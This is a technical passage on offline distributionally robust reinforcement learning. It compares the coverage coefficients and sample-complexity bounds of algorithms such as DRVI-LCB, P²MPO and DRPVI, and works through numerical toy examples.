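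$$V_1^{\star,\rho}(\mu)-V_1^{\hat\pi,\rho}(\mu)\le2\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_h^{\pi^\star,\tilde P}}\big[b_h(s,a)\big]\le2\sup_{P\in\mathcal{U}^\rho(P^0)}\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_h^{\pi^\star,P}}\big[b_h(s,a)\big].$$

When the penalty for the right action at B is 1, that state-action pair adds 0.002 to the ordinary bound and up to 0.402 to the robust bound.

The last step replaces $\tilde P$ with a supremum because $\tilde P$ depends on the log through $\hat V$. Pessimism removes the need to know in advance which policy the algorithm will return, but not the need to know which model will be worst for $\hat V$. Pessimism can even make the problem worse, because the penalties are largest where records are few. This makes $\hat V$ lowest in those states, and the worst model for $\hat V$ tends to move probability to them.

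Covering the true worst model is not enough for this algorithm. Suppose the start can also lead to a third state C, with nominal probability 0.00001. C has a true value of 0.95, but its estimated value is 0 because the data contain no records of it. Under the true worst model, the shifted probability of 0.2 still goes to B, which has value 0.9, and the robust value of the start is still about 0.98. Under the worst model for $\hat V$, the 0.2 goes to C, and the estimate drops to about 0.80. If the start offers a second action that is well covered by the data and has a robust value of 0.9, the algorithm chooses it and loses 0.08 in robust value. In the ordinary problem, the missing records of C would have lowered the estimate by only about 0.00001.

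### Worst-case coverage and the robust clipped coefficient

Shi and Chi measure coverage by taking the clipped coefficient of Li and colleagues and adding a maximum over the uncertainty set:

$$C^\star_{\text{rob}}=\max_{h,s,a}\ \sup_{P\in\mathcal{U}^\rho(P^0)}\frac{\min\{d_h^{\pi^\star,P}(s,a),\,1/S\}}{d_h^{\pi^b,P^0}(s,a)},\qquad\text{with }0/0=0.$$

The numerator ranges over every model in the set, while the denominator always uses $P^0$ because the data come from $P^0$. At $\rho=0$, the definition reduces to the ordinary clipped coefficient. The running example has five states (the start, G, B, success and failure), so the clipping threshold is 1/5, and clipping lowers the largest ratio from 402 to 400.

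The policy in the numerator is always $\pi^\star$, so the log need not include the wrong action at B or anything else that $\pi^\star$ would not do in any model. The earlier guarantees for robust learning that Shi and Chi compare with theirs all required data on every state-action pair. Worst-case coverage requires data only on the actions of $\pi^\star$, but at every state that $\pi^\star$ can reach in at least one model in the set.

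The number of states the log must cover depends on the divergence. A KL ball contains no model with new next states, so in any model of the set $\pi^\star$ can reach only state-action pairs that it also reaches in $P^0$. $C^\star_{\text{rob}}$ is then finite as long as the behaviour policy reaches those pairs too, although the ratios can be larger than in $P^0$. A KL radius of 0.05 around the first transition lets the probability of B rise from 0.001 to about 0.023, which gives a ratio of 46. A radius of 0.89 lets it rise to 0.201, as in the TV example. A full TV ball, by contrast, can move probability to any state, so from the second step onwards the log must contain every state, each with the action that $\pi^\star$ takes there. Full coverage would additionally require only the other actions.

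Under TV, a state with nominal probability $p$ after some action can become up to $1+\rho/p$ times as likely. For $\rho=0.2$, this factor is 1.4 when $p=0.5$ and 201 when $p=0.001$. The factors multiply along a path. If the agent can reach a state only through two successive transitions of probability 0.001, and both can change, the state's occupancy can rise from one in a million to about 0.04, a factor of about 40,000. Long tasks with rare but harmful events can therefore have a very large $C^\star_{\text{rob}}$ even when the behaviour policy is excellent.

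The coefficient stays small if a simulator can start from any chosen state. Shi and Chi consider a log that contains every state-action pair equally often at every step. Each pair then has occupancy $1/(SA)$, so $C^\star_{\text{rob}}$ is at most $(1/S)/(1/(SA))=A$ for any radius. In the running example, the coefficient would be at most 2 instead of 400.

### The rate of DRVI-LCB

To turn the error bound into a sample size, one needs a formula for the penalties. For KL balls, Shi and Chi use the equivalent expression

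$$\inf_{p\in\mathcal{U}^\rho(P^0_{h,s,a})}pV=\sup_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{-\lambda\log\Big(\sum_{s'}P^0_{h,s,a}(s')\,e^{-V(s')/\lambda}\Big)-\lambda\rho\Big\},$$

in which the best $\lambda$ is at most $H/\rho$. The exponential gives most weight to next states with low values, and these may be rare. After $N$ records, the estimate of a probability $p$ is off by about $\sqrt{p/N}$, a relative error of $1/\sqrt{pN}$. The logarithm turns the relative error into an absolute one, and the factor $\lambda$ multiplies it by up to $H/\rho$. This explains the form of their penalty,

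$$b_h(s,a)=\min\bigg\{c\,\frac{H}{\rho}\sqrt{\frac{\log(KHS/\delta)}{\hat P_{\min,h}(s,a)\,N_h(s,a)}},\ H\bigg\},$$

where $c$ is a constant, $\delta$ is the acceptable failure probability, $N_h(s,a)$ is the number of records and $\hat P_{\min,h}(s,a)$ is the smallest positive next-state probability in the estimate. Without records the penalty is $H$.

The rest follows the ordinary calculation. $C^\star_{\text{rob}}$ may take its maximum in different models for different pairs, but the error bound uses the occupancies of one model at a time, and these still sum to 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

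$$V_1^{\star,\rho}(\mu)-V_1^{\hat\pi,\rho}(\mu)\le c_0\frac{H^2}{\rho}\sqrt{\frac{S\,C^\star_{\text{rob}}\log^2(KHS/\delta)}{P^\star_{\min}K}},$$

where $c_0$ is a constant and $P^\star_{\min}$ is the smallest positive nominal probability of any next state after an action of $\pi^\star$. The number of episodes needed for accuracy $\varepsilon$ is of order $H^4SC^\star_{\text{rob}}/(P^\star_{\min}\rho^2\varepsilon^2)$, up to logarithms. Compared with the ordinary bound, the robust one replaces $C^\star_{\text{clipped}}$ by $C^\star_{\text{rob}}$ and adds a factor $H/(P^\star_{\min}\rho^2)$. With $P^\star_{\min}=0.001$ and $\rho=0.2$, that factor is $25{,}000H$.

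Part of this bound is probably slack, because it goes to infinity as $\rho$ goes to zero even though the robust problem then becomes the ordinary one. By Pinsker's inequality, every model in a KL ball of radius $\rho$ is within $\sqrt{\rho/2}$ of $P^0$ in total variation at each state-action pair, so robust and ordinary values differ by at most $H^2\sqrt{\rho/2}$. For a tiny radius, one could therefore run the ordinary algorithm. However, Shi and Chi's lower bounds, which cover very small radii and a narrow range of large ones, do contain $C^\star_{\text{rob}}$.

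The theorem also requires the number of episodes $K$ to exceed a constant times $\log(KHS/\delta)/(d^b_{\min}P^b_{\min})$, where $d^b_{\min}$ is the smallest positive occupancy in the data and $P^b_{\min}$ is the smallest positive next-state probability after any recorded action. In the running example, this is nearly three million episodes before constants and logarithms, whereas comparing the two success rates works well after 20,000. The minimum also depends on state-action pairs that $\pi^\star$ never uses. If the behaviour policy throws a toy once in a million episodes, the required number of episodes grows, even though the throw has no effect on $C^\star_{\text{rob}}$.

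Shi and Chi test the algorithm on a betting game in which a gambler stakes money on up to 100 coin flips and wins by reaching a balance of 50 before going broke. The nominal coin lands heads with probability 0.6. With 100 samples for every state, action and step, DRVI-LCB had a smaller gap at every starting balance than the same robust algorithm without penalties. In a second test, the ordinary optimal policy did best when the coin was close to nominal, but much worse than the robust policies when the probability of heads fell below about 0.5. These results support both the penalties and the robust objective. They provide little evidence about $C^\star_{\text{rob}}$, because the samples were drawn either evenly from all pairs or by a policy that bets at random, and no experiment varied the coverage.

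Tighter results exist for problems with a single decision. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees a random context, chooses one action and receives a reward. The running example is essentially of this type, with G and B as contexts. Luong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, let both the distribution of contexts and the rewards shift. They limit each shift by its transport cost, meaning the amount of probability moved times a chosen cost for each move. If every move between different contexts costs 1, this is the TV distance. Earlier guarantees with separate limits for contexts and rewards needed data on every combination of context and action. Luong and colleagues need only coverage of the optimal robust policy under every permitted context distribution. For $n$ records with $m$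 contexts, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and $D$, their gap is of order

$$D\,C\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(mA/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C$ is their own robust coverage coefficient, and they prove a lower bound of the same order. This $C$ stands outside the square root, so its values are not comparable with Shi and Chi's. Neither the radius nor a smallest probability appears as a separate factor.

Their algorithm also shows which sampling errors affect the choice of policy. It subtracts one penalty for each combination of context and action, and another for the error in the estimated context distribution. The second penalty is the same for every policy, so it never changes the choice. In the running example, the number of records at B matters for the decision there, but it makes no difference whether the estimated probability of G is 0.998 or 0.999. With two contexts, two actions and $\delta=0.05$,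 the first penalty is still at its maximum of $D$ after five records and falls to about $0.4D$ after 50.

### Double pessimism

DRVI-LCB counts visits to each state-action pair and uses a penalty specific to KL balls, so it does not extend directly to large state spaces or other uncertainty sets. The algorithm of Blanchet and colleagues, Doubly Pessimistic Model-based Policy Optimization (P²MPO), replaces the penalties with a second infimum. It first fits a model $\hat P^0$ to the log by maximum likelihood, and then builds a confidence region $\widehat{\mathcal P}$ containing every candidate model $P$ with

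$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\big\|P_h(\cdot\mid s_h^k,a_h^k)-\hat P_h^0(\cdot\mid s_h^k,a_h^k)\big\|_1^2\le\xi\quad\text{at every step }h,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is twice the TV distance and the tolerance $\xi$ shrinks roughly like $1/K$. The condition limits an average over the records. A pair with five records in 10,000 hardly affects that average, so its next-state distribution can vary widely within the region, whereas a pair with thousands of records is almost fixed. The algorithm returns the policy that maximises

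$$J(\pi)=\inf_{P\in\widehat{\mathcal P}}\ \inf_{P'\in\mathcal{U}^\rho(P)}V_1^{\pi,P'}(\mu).$$

The outer infimum accounts for sampling error and the inner one for the deliberate perturbation. Suppose the region in the running example includes success probabilities as low as 0.5 for the right action at B and 0.1 for the wrong one, but leaves almost no uncertainty about the first transition. Then $J$ is about $0.799+0.201\times0.5\approx0.90$ for the policy with the right action and 0.82 for the other. More data would raise the 0.5 towards 0.9, but the 0.201 would remain because it comes from the perturbation.

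Coverage enters the guarantee through the "robust partial coverage coefficient"

$$C^\star_{\text{part}}=\max_h\sup_{P\in\mathcal{U}^\rho(P^0)}\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_h^{\pi^b,P^0}}\left[\left(\frac{d_h^{\pi^\star,P}(s,a)}{d_h^{\pi^b,P^0}(s,a)}\right)^2\right],$$

which counts as infinite if $\pi^\star$ can reach a pair with zero occupancy in the data. The square comes from the proof. If $P^0$ lies in the confidence region, $J(\pi)$ is at most the robust value of $\pi$ for every policy. Since $\hat\pi$ maximises $J$, the gap is at most $V_1^{\star,\rho}(\mu)-J(\pi^\star)$, which involves only $\pi^\star$. Now let $e_h(s,a)$ be the difference between a robust backup around a model in the region and one around $P^0$. The recursion from before bounds the gap by the sum of $\mathbb{E}[|e_h|]$ over the steps, with the expectation under the occupancy of $\pi^\star$ in some model of $\mathcal{U}^\rho(P^0)$.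 The log controls errors only under its own occupancy, so the proof multiplies by the ratio of the two occupancies and applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

$$V_1^{\star,\rho}(\mu)-V_1^{\hat\pi,\rho}(\mu)\le\sqrt{C^\star_{\text{part}}}\ \sum_{h=1}^H\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_h^{\pi^b,P^0}}\big[e_h(s,a)^2\big]}.$$

For TV balls and a finite state space, Blanchet and colleagues obtain a gap of order $H^2\sqrt{C^\star_{\text{part}}S^2A/K}$, up to logarithms, with no $1/\rho$ and no smallest probability. The TV backup is an ordinary average of capped values minus a term that does not depend on $P^0$, so an error in $P^0$ affects it no more than it would affect an ordinary average. For KL balls, the bound has an additional factor $e^{H/\underline\lambda}/\rho$, where $\underline\lambda$ is an assumed lower bound on the best $\lambda$ in the dual formula. This factor can grow exponentially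 with the number of steps. Blanchet and colleagues write that Shi and Chi's techniques would remove the exponential for finite state spaces, but the bound would then depend on $1/d^b_{\min}$ and $1/P^\star_{\min}$.

The advantage of P²MPO is that the same theorem applies to kernel and neural network models and to factored processes, in which the state consists of several variables that each depend on a few others. With 20 binary variables that each depend on two, there are about a million states, so the factor $S^2A$ is about $10^{12}A$, while the factored version of the bound has $3{,}200A$ instead. The coverage coefficient does not shrink in the same way, since it still compares occupancies of complete states. Another drawback is that the guarantee is about the number of episodes, not computing time, and the definition of $J$ alone provides no fast way to search through all policies and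 two nested sets of models.

*Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) makes a related assumption for processes with known features and an unknown weight vector. The data need to cover only what $\pi^\star$ visits under the worst-case transitions. For TV sets, the gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$, up to logarithms.

### How the two coefficients compare

$C^\star_{\text{part}}$ is the average of the occupancy ratio along the path of $\pi^\star$, in the model where this average is largest. In the running example it is

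$$\frac{0.799^2}{0.999}+\frac{0.201^2}{0.0005}\approx81,$$

compared with 1.001 when $\rho=0$. It is below the largest ratio of 402 because $\pi^\star$ is at B only a fifth of the time even in the worst model.

For finite state spaces, the August 2023 revision of the paper by Blanchet and colleagues gives the inequality $C^\star_{\text{part}}\le(C^\star_{\text{rob}})^2$. The main text of the conference version describes the two coefficients only as "similar". The inequality holds in the running example, where $81\le400^2$, but it is false in general. The average ratio under the data's own occupancy is 1, so the average squared ratio is at least 1, which gives $C^\star_{\text{part}}\ge1$. But $C^\star_{\text{rob}}$ is clipped and can be as small as $1/S$. For example, suppose there are ten states and the agent stays in the first one forever, both in the data and under $\pi^\star$. A KL ball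 around a deterministic transition contains only that transition, so the agent stays in the first state under every model in the uncertainty set. Then $C^\star_{\text{rob}}=0.1$ and its square is 0.01, but $C^\star_{\text{part}}=1$.

The failure can also occur with a coefficient above 1. Suppose the agent can never leave the state it starts in, the data are spread evenly over ten states and two actions, and $\pi^\star$ always starts in the first state. Then $C^\star_{\text{rob}}=0.1/0.05=2$, whose square is 4, and $C^\star_{\text{part}}=1/0.05=20$.

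A correct version is $C^\star_{\text{part}}\le S\,C^\star_{\text{rob}}$. Fix a model, and let $d$ and $d^b$ be the occupancies of $\pi^\star$ and the data at some pair. If $d\le1/S$, clipping has no effect and $d/d^b\le C^\star_{\text{rob}}$. If $d>1/S$, the definition gives $1/d^b\le S\,C^\star_{\text{rob}}$, and $d/d^b\le1/d^b$ because $d\le1$. Every ratio is therefore at most $S\,C^\star_{\text{rob}}$, and so is their average. Both counterexamples attain equality. If the ratios are not clipped, the original inequality holds even without the square, because an average ratio cannot exceed the largest one.

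The theorem for P²MPO does not use the inequality, so the error does not affect its rates. The error does matter when one converts those rates to Shi and Chi's coefficient. The TV bound requires on the order of $H^4C^\star_{\text{part}}S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, which becomes at most $H^4C^\star_{\text{rob}}S^3A/\varepsilon^2$. The false inequality would give $H^4(C^\star_{\text{rob}})^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2$, which is too small by a factor of five in the example with evenly spread data.

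## Coverage with linear function approximation

$C^\star_{\text{rob}}$ and $C^\star_{\text{part}}$ compare occupancies one state-action pair at a time. In the ordinary problem, a linear model let us compare them by feature direction instead. The same approach works in the robust problem only when the uncertainty set fits the linear model. If every state-action pair has its own TV ball, the robust backup is generally not linear in the features. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) describes it as a key challenge for the whole area that a robust backup of a function from one of the usual classes can fall outside that class.

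### The d-rectangular set

Liu and Xu (2024), in *Minimax Optimal and Computationally Efficient Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a set that keeps the backup linear. They take the case where the features are non-negative, sum to 1 and mix $d$ probability distributions $\nu_{h,i}$, called factor distributions. The set puts a TV ball around each factor:

$$\mathcal{U}^\rho(P^0_{h,s,a})=\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i(s,a)\,q_i:\ \mathrm{TV}(q_i,\nu_{h,i})\le\rho\ \text{for every } i\Big\}.$$

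In the $d$-rectangular set, perturbations apply to the factor distributions. If one factor describes how soft toys land and the other how hard toys land, a perturbation changes these two distributions, and the landing distribution of a half-soft toy is a mixture of them. If every state-action pair has its own coordinate, the $d$-rectangular set reduces to the $(s,a)$-rectangular set.

The $d$-rectangular set is never larger than the TV ball of the same radius around the mixture, and it is often smaller. Suppose soft toys always land in the bin, worth 4, hard toys always land on the table, worth 2, and a knocked-over bin is worth 0. A half-soft toy then lands in the bin or on the table with probability ½ each. With $\rho=0.2$, the TV ball around that distribution allows 0.2 of probability to move from the bin to the knocked-over bin, so the worst-case average is $0.3\times4+0.5\times2=2.2$.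 In the $d$-rectangular set, each factor can lose 0.2 but has weight ½, so at most 0.1 moves from each place and the worst-case average is $0.4\times4+0.4\times2=2.4$.

Because the features are non-negative, the infimum can be taken factor by factor:

$$\inf_{p\in\mathcal{U}^\rho(P^0_{h,s,a})}pV=\sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i(s,a)\inf_{\mathrm{TV}(q_i,\nu_{h,i})\le\rho}q_iV.$$

Because the infima on the right do not depend on the state or action, an algorithm has only $d$ numbers to estimate at each step, as in the ordinary linear problem.

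### DRPVI step by step

Every recorded next state comes from a mixture of the factor distributions, so the log contains no draws from the factors themselves. Liu and Xu's algorithm, distributionally robust pessimistic value iteration (DRPVI), separates the factors by regression. It treats the rewards as known, starts from $\hat V_{H+1}=0$ and works backwards. At each step $h$ it does the following.

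1. For a given cap $\alpha$, it replaces the estimated value of each recorded next state by the truncated value $\min\{\hat V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}^k),\alpha\}$.

2. It regresses the truncated values on the features by ridge regression:

$$\hat z_h(\alpha)=\Lambda_h^{-1}\sum_{k=1}^K\phi(s_h^k,a_h^k)\min\{\hat V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}^k),\alpha\}.$$

The $i$-th entry estimates the average truncated value under the factor $\nu_{h,i}$.

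3. For each coordinate separately, it looks for the best cap:

$$\hat w_{h,i}=\max_{0\le\alpha\le H}\Big\{\hat z_{h,i}(\alpha)-\rho\Big(\alpha-\min_{s'}\min\{\hat V_{h+1}(s'),\alpha\}\Big)\Big\}.$$

This is the dual formula for TV balls with an estimate in place of the unknown average.

4. It subtracts a penalty and clips the result to the range of possible values:

$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=\Big[\phi(s,a)^\top(\theta_h+\hat w_h)-\beta_1\sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i(s,a)\sqrt{(\Lambda_h^{-1})_{ii}}\,\Big]_{[0,\,H-h+1]}.$$

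5. It takes the action with the highest $\hat Q_h(s,a)$ in each state, and that highest value becomes $\hat V_h(s)$.

If the toy example uses the true averages instead of estimates, the best cap is 4 for the soft factor and 2 for the hard one. The maxima are $4-0.2\times4=3.2$ and $2-0.2\times2=1.6$, which average to the 2.4 found earlier.

Step 3 requires $d$ one-dimensional searches, regardless of the number of states. Using a separate ball for every state-action pair would require one search per pair. Finding the minimum over all next states can still require a lot of computation, although Liu and Xu report that a standard numerical optimiser handles the maximisation in practice.

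### The two bounds side by side

Up to constants and logarithms, the bounds of PEVI for the ordinary problem and DRPVI for the robust one are

$$\text{PEVI:}\quad dH\,\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_h^{\pi^\star,P^0}}\Big[\|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}\Big],$$

$$\text{DRPVI:}\quad \sqrt d\,H\sup_{P\in\mathcal{U}^\rho(P^0)}\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_h^{\pi^\star,P}}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i(s,a)\sqrt{(\Lambda_h^{-1})_{ii}}\Big].$$

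DRPVI's smaller multiplier comes from Liu and Xu's proof, not from robustness. They split $\hat V_{h+1}$ into the true robust value function, which does not depend on the log, and a small remainder. They then need to bound the main error for only one fixed function instead of every function that the algorithm might have produced. For the ordinary problem, Jin and colleagues remark that splitting the sample would improve the factor $d$ in their multiplier, and Liu and Xu list a later algorithm that also has $\sqrt d\,H$.

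The supremum comes from the same recursion as for finite state spaces. The worst model for $\hat V$ now consists of $d$ perturbed factors at each step. These factors depend on the logged data, so the bound accounts for every model in the set.

The sum over coordinates is new and comes from the separate caps. An ordinary regression has a single vector of errors $e$, and the error in the backup is $\phi^\top e$, where an overestimate in one coordinate can offset an underestimate in another. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this error by $\|\phi\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}$ times the size of $e$. In DRPVI, each coordinate comes from a regression with its own cap and so has its own error vector. These errors may not offset each other, so the proof has to add their absolute values. By the triangle inequality, the sum over coordinates is never smaller than $\|\phi\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}$.

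The sum over coordinates can be much larger than $\|\phi\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}$. Suppose the log contains only 400 drops of half-soft toys, with features $(½,½)$. Then $\|\phi\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}$ for a half-soft toy is about 0.05, but the sum is about 0.71, and it stays above 0.70 no matter how many more of these drops are added. For the ordinary problem, this log is ideal if the optimal policy drops only half-soft toys.

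The robust problem needs more coverage than the ordinary one. If half-soft toys land in the bin half the time and on the table half the time, the data fit the earlier example, in which soft toys always land in the bin and hard toys always land on the table. The data fit equally well if soft and hard toys each land in either place half the time. The ordinary value is 3 in both cases. The robust value is 2.4 in the first case but 2.2 in the second, because in the second each factor can lose its whole 0.2 from the bin. If another action is known to have a robust value of 2.3, no number of half-soft drops alone can show which action is better.

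### A two-feature example

Both changes show up in a task with two steps. At the first step the arm picks up a toy, with features $(1,0)$. Under $P^0$ the toy is mostly soft with probability 0.99 and mostly hard with probability 0.01, and these are the only possible states at the second step. Dropping the toy then has features $(0.9,0.1)$ if it is mostly soft and $(0.1,0.9)$ if it is mostly hard. The behaviour policy is $\pi^\star$ itself, and the log has 1,000 episodes, 990 with mostly soft toys and 10 with mostly hard ones. This gives

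$$\Lambda_2=\begin{pmatrix}803&90\\90&19\end{pmatrix},\qquad \sqrt{(\Lambda_2^{-1})_{11}}\approx0.052,\qquad \sqrt{(\Lambda_2^{-1})_{22}}\approx0.335.$$

The data cover the hard factor poorly. For a mostly soft toy, the sum over coordinates is $0.9\times0.052+0.1\times0.335\approx0.080$. With $\rho=0.2$, the worst model raises the probability of a mostly hard toy from 0.01 to 0.21.

| | $\lVert\phi\rVert_{\Lambda_2^{-1}}$ | Sum over coordinates |
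|---|---|---|
| Mostly soft toy | 0.032 | 0.080 |
| Mostly hard toy | 0.298 | 0.307 |
| Average under $P^0$ | 0.034 | 0.082 |
| Average under the worst model | 0.088 | 0.127 |

At this step, the PEVI bound contains the 0.034 and the DRPVI bound contains the 0.127. The sum over coordinates is linear in the features, so its average depends only on the average feature vector. The perturbation raises the average weight of the hard factor from 0.108 to 0.268, and each unit of that weight adds 0.335 to the sum instead of 0.052.

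### When nominal data are enough

The supremum becomes harmless if the log covers every feature direction. Liu and Xu measure this by

$$\kappa=\min_h\lambda_{\min}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_h^{\pi^b,P^0}}\big[\phi(s,a)\phi(s,a)^\top\big]\Big),$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue, and they assume $\kappa>0$. The definition involves only the behaviour policy and the nominal model.

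With enough episodes, $\kappa>0$ makes $\Lambda_h$ large in every direction, and with high probability $(\Lambda_h^{-1})_{ii}\le4/(\kappa K)$ for every $i$. Since the features sum to 1,

$$\sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i(s,a)\sqrt{(\Lambda_h^{-1})_{ii}}\le\frac{2}{\sqrt{\kappa K}}\sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i(s,a)=\frac{2}{\sqrt{\kappa K}}.$$

The right-hand side is the same for every state and action, so it no longer matters which of them a perturbed model makes more likely. Adding up the $H$ steps and multiplying by $\sqrt d\,H$ gives a gap of order

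$$\frac{\sqrt d\,H^2}{\sqrt{\kappa K}}.$$

Data from the nominal model can therefore be enough for the robust problem, even if the worst model often leads to states that the log rarely contains. In the example, suppose the arm can also throw a mostly soft toy, and a thrown soft toy bounces like a hard one, with features $(0.1,0.9)$. If the behaviour policy throws half of its soft toys, the smallest eigenvalue at the second step rises from 0.0078 to about 0.32. The sum over coordinates is then about 0.051 for either kind of toy, so its average under the worst model is also about 0.051. Mostly hard toys still make up only 1% of the log. The assumption that the features are right makes up for the missing records, so the guarantee no longer holds if thrown soft toys do not in fact bounce like hard ones.

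$\kappa$ is a strict measure of coverage. No feature vector is longer than 1, so the eigenvalues of the feature covariance matrix sum to at most 1. The smallest eigenvalue, $\kappa$, is therefore at most $1/d$, and the best possible rate is $dH^2/\sqrt K$. $\kappa$ also depends on coverage of directions that $\pi^\star$ never uses in any model. At the first step of the example, the features are always $(1,0)$, which makes $\kappa$ zero for the whole task even though no information about the second factor is needed at that step. The assumption also rules out states that appear only in perturbed models.

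The theorem requires $K$ to exceed both $512\log(2dH^2/\delta)/\kappa^2$ and $20{,}449\,d^2H^2/\kappa$. With two features, two steps and $\delta=0.05$, the requirement is about a million episodes for $\kappa=0.32$ and nearly 50 million for $\kappa=0.0078$. These thresholds are probably far from tight. With only 100 episodes in Liu and Xu's simulations, DRPVI withstood perturbations better than PEVI on a task with five states and three steps. A uniformly random policy collected these episodes, so the simulations provide little evidence about poorly covered datasets.

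### VA-DRPVI and range shrinkage

Liu and Xu's second algorithm, the variance-aware VA-DRPVI, uses a separate dataset to estimate the variance of each record's next-step value, then divides the record's contribution to the regression by that variance. High-variance records therefore count less. The multiplier in the bound falls from $\sqrt d\,H$ to $\sqrt d$, and a variance-weighted matrix replaces $\Lambda_h$. The new bound is never worse in order than the old one, because no variance exceeds $H^2$.

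For robust problems it can be much better, since robust values differ less between states than ordinary ones. Suppose the worst next state is worth 0. The TV ball always contains the distribution that moves a fraction $\rho$ of all probability to that state, so the highest value at step $h$ is at most 1 plus $(1-\rho)$ times the highest value at step $h+1$. Repeating this gives a geometric series:

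$$\max_sV_h^{\pi,\rho}(s)-\min_sV_h^{\pi,\rho}(s)\le\frac{1-(1-\rho)^{H-h+1}}{\rho}.$$

Liu and Xu call this "range shrinkage" and prove it without assuming that the worst state has value 0. With 20 steps and $\rho=0.2$, robust values at the first step differ by at most 4.9, while ordinary values can differ by 20. VA-DRPVI's gap is of order $\sqrt d\,H\min\{1/\rho,H\}/\sqrt{\kappa K}$. A larger radius thus makes each estimate easier but also enlarges the set of models over which the log must cover $\pi^\star$.

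### Weaker and stronger coverage conditions

The DRPVI bound contains worst-case coverage, but its theorem assumes the stronger condition $\kappa>0$. *Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Shi and Chi, 2024) proves the same bound without any coverage assumption. Its algorithm, DROP, was developed independently of DRPVI and uses the same kind of penalty. DROP first subsamples the log so that the data for different steps are statistically independent.

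To get a rate from the bound, one needs to say how well the log covers $\pi^\star$. For the ordinary problem, Jin and colleagues assume that for some constant $c>0$

$$\Lambda_h\succeq I+cK\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_h^{\pi^\star,P^0}}\big[\phi(s,a)\phi(s,a)^\top\big],$$

where $A\succeq B$ means that $A-B$ has no negative eigenvalue. The robust version of Blanchet and colleagues replaces the expectation by a matrix whose only non-zero entry is $\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_h^{\pi^\star,P}}[\phi_i(s,a)^2]$, in position $(i,i)$, and requires the inequality for every coordinate $i$ and every model $P$ in the set. Both differences between the PEVI and DRPVI bounds reappear here.

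Wang and colleagues turn this condition into a clipped coefficient. Write $\Sigma_{b,h}$ for the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ in the data at step $h$. When this matrix is invertible at every step, their coefficient comes to

$$C^\star_{\text{lin}}=d\,\max_{h,i}\sup_{P\in\mathcal{U}^\rho(P^0)}\min\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_h^{\pi^\star,P}}\big[\phi_i(s,a)^2\big],\,\tfrac1d\Big\}\,\big(\Sigma_{b,h}^{-1}\big)_{ii}.$$

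In the two-feature example without throws, the coefficient at the second step is about 45. With $\rho=0$ it would still be 4.6, even though the data come from $\pi^\star$, because the condition treats the coordinates separately. At the first step, where $\kappa$ is zero, the general definition gives only 1, since $\pi^\star$ never uses the missing direction. The log with only half-soft toys has an infinite coefficient, as it should.

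| Algorithm | What the log must cover | Episodes for accuracy $\varepsilon$, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| P²MPO (Blanchet and colleagues) | Every coordinate that $\pi^\star$ uses in any model | $d^4H^4C_1^\star/\varepsilon^2$ |
| DROP (Wang and colleagues) | The same, with clipping | $d^2H^4C^\star_{\text{lin}}/\varepsilon^2$ |
| DRPVI (Liu and Xu) | Every feature direction | $dH^4/(\kappa\varepsilon^2)$ |
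| VA-DRPVI (Liu and Xu) | Every feature direction | $dH^2\min\{1/\rho,H\}^2/(\kappa\varepsilon^2)$ |

Here $C_1^\star$ is the unclipped coefficient corresponding to Blanchet and colleagues' condition. Since $C^\star_{\text{lin}}\le d\,C_1^\star$, DROP needs fewer episodes by a factor of at least $d$. Under the assumption $\kappa>0$, DROP has the same rate as DRPVI.

The rates for DROP hold only once $K$ exceeds a constant times $\log(KH/\delta)/d^b_{\min}$, a condition the table omits. Here $d^b_{\min}$ is again the smallest positive occupancy of any state-action pair in the data. If the data contain a million equally likely images, DROP needs more than a million episodes to reach these rates, whatever the number of features. The minimum sample size therefore still depends on the number of states, which the linear model was supposed to prevent. DRPVI's thresholds involve only $d$, $H$, $\kappa$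 and $\delta$, and the general bound for DROP has no such condition.

*Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Structured f-Divergence Regularization* (Tang, Liu and Xu, 2024) replaces the fixed radius with a penalty. It allows any factor distributions but adds $\lambda$ times their divergence from the nominal factors to the value. The bound again has a sum over coordinates and a supremum, now over models whose factors diverge from the nominal ones by at most the largest optimal value divided by $\lambda$. TV never exceeds 1, so when $\lambda$ is below the largest optimal value, this limit excludes no models, and the data must cover what $\pi^\star$ does in every model that mixes $d$ factors in the given proportions.

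With a TV penalty, however, the separate coordinates seem unnecessary. Tang and colleagues show that the worst case is the nominal average of the next-step values after each is capped at the lowest value plus $\lambda$. All coordinates share this cap, so a single regression is enough and its errors can offset each other. In the half-soft example with $\lambda=3$, both explanations of the log give $½\times3+½\times2=2.5$. The algorithm still uses the sum over coordinates as its penalty, so the published guarantee does not benefit from using a single regression.

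The strongest condition appears in an online setting, where the algorithm collects its own data from the nominal model. *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (Gu, He and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty for departing from a reference policy. To obtain a rate, it assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of the average $\phi\phi^\top$ is at least some $\alpha>0$ under every policy, whereas $\kappa$ concerns only the behaviour policy. With a fixed starting state, a deterministic policy produces a single feature vector at the first step, so the condition fails for any $d>1$ unless one excludes such policies.

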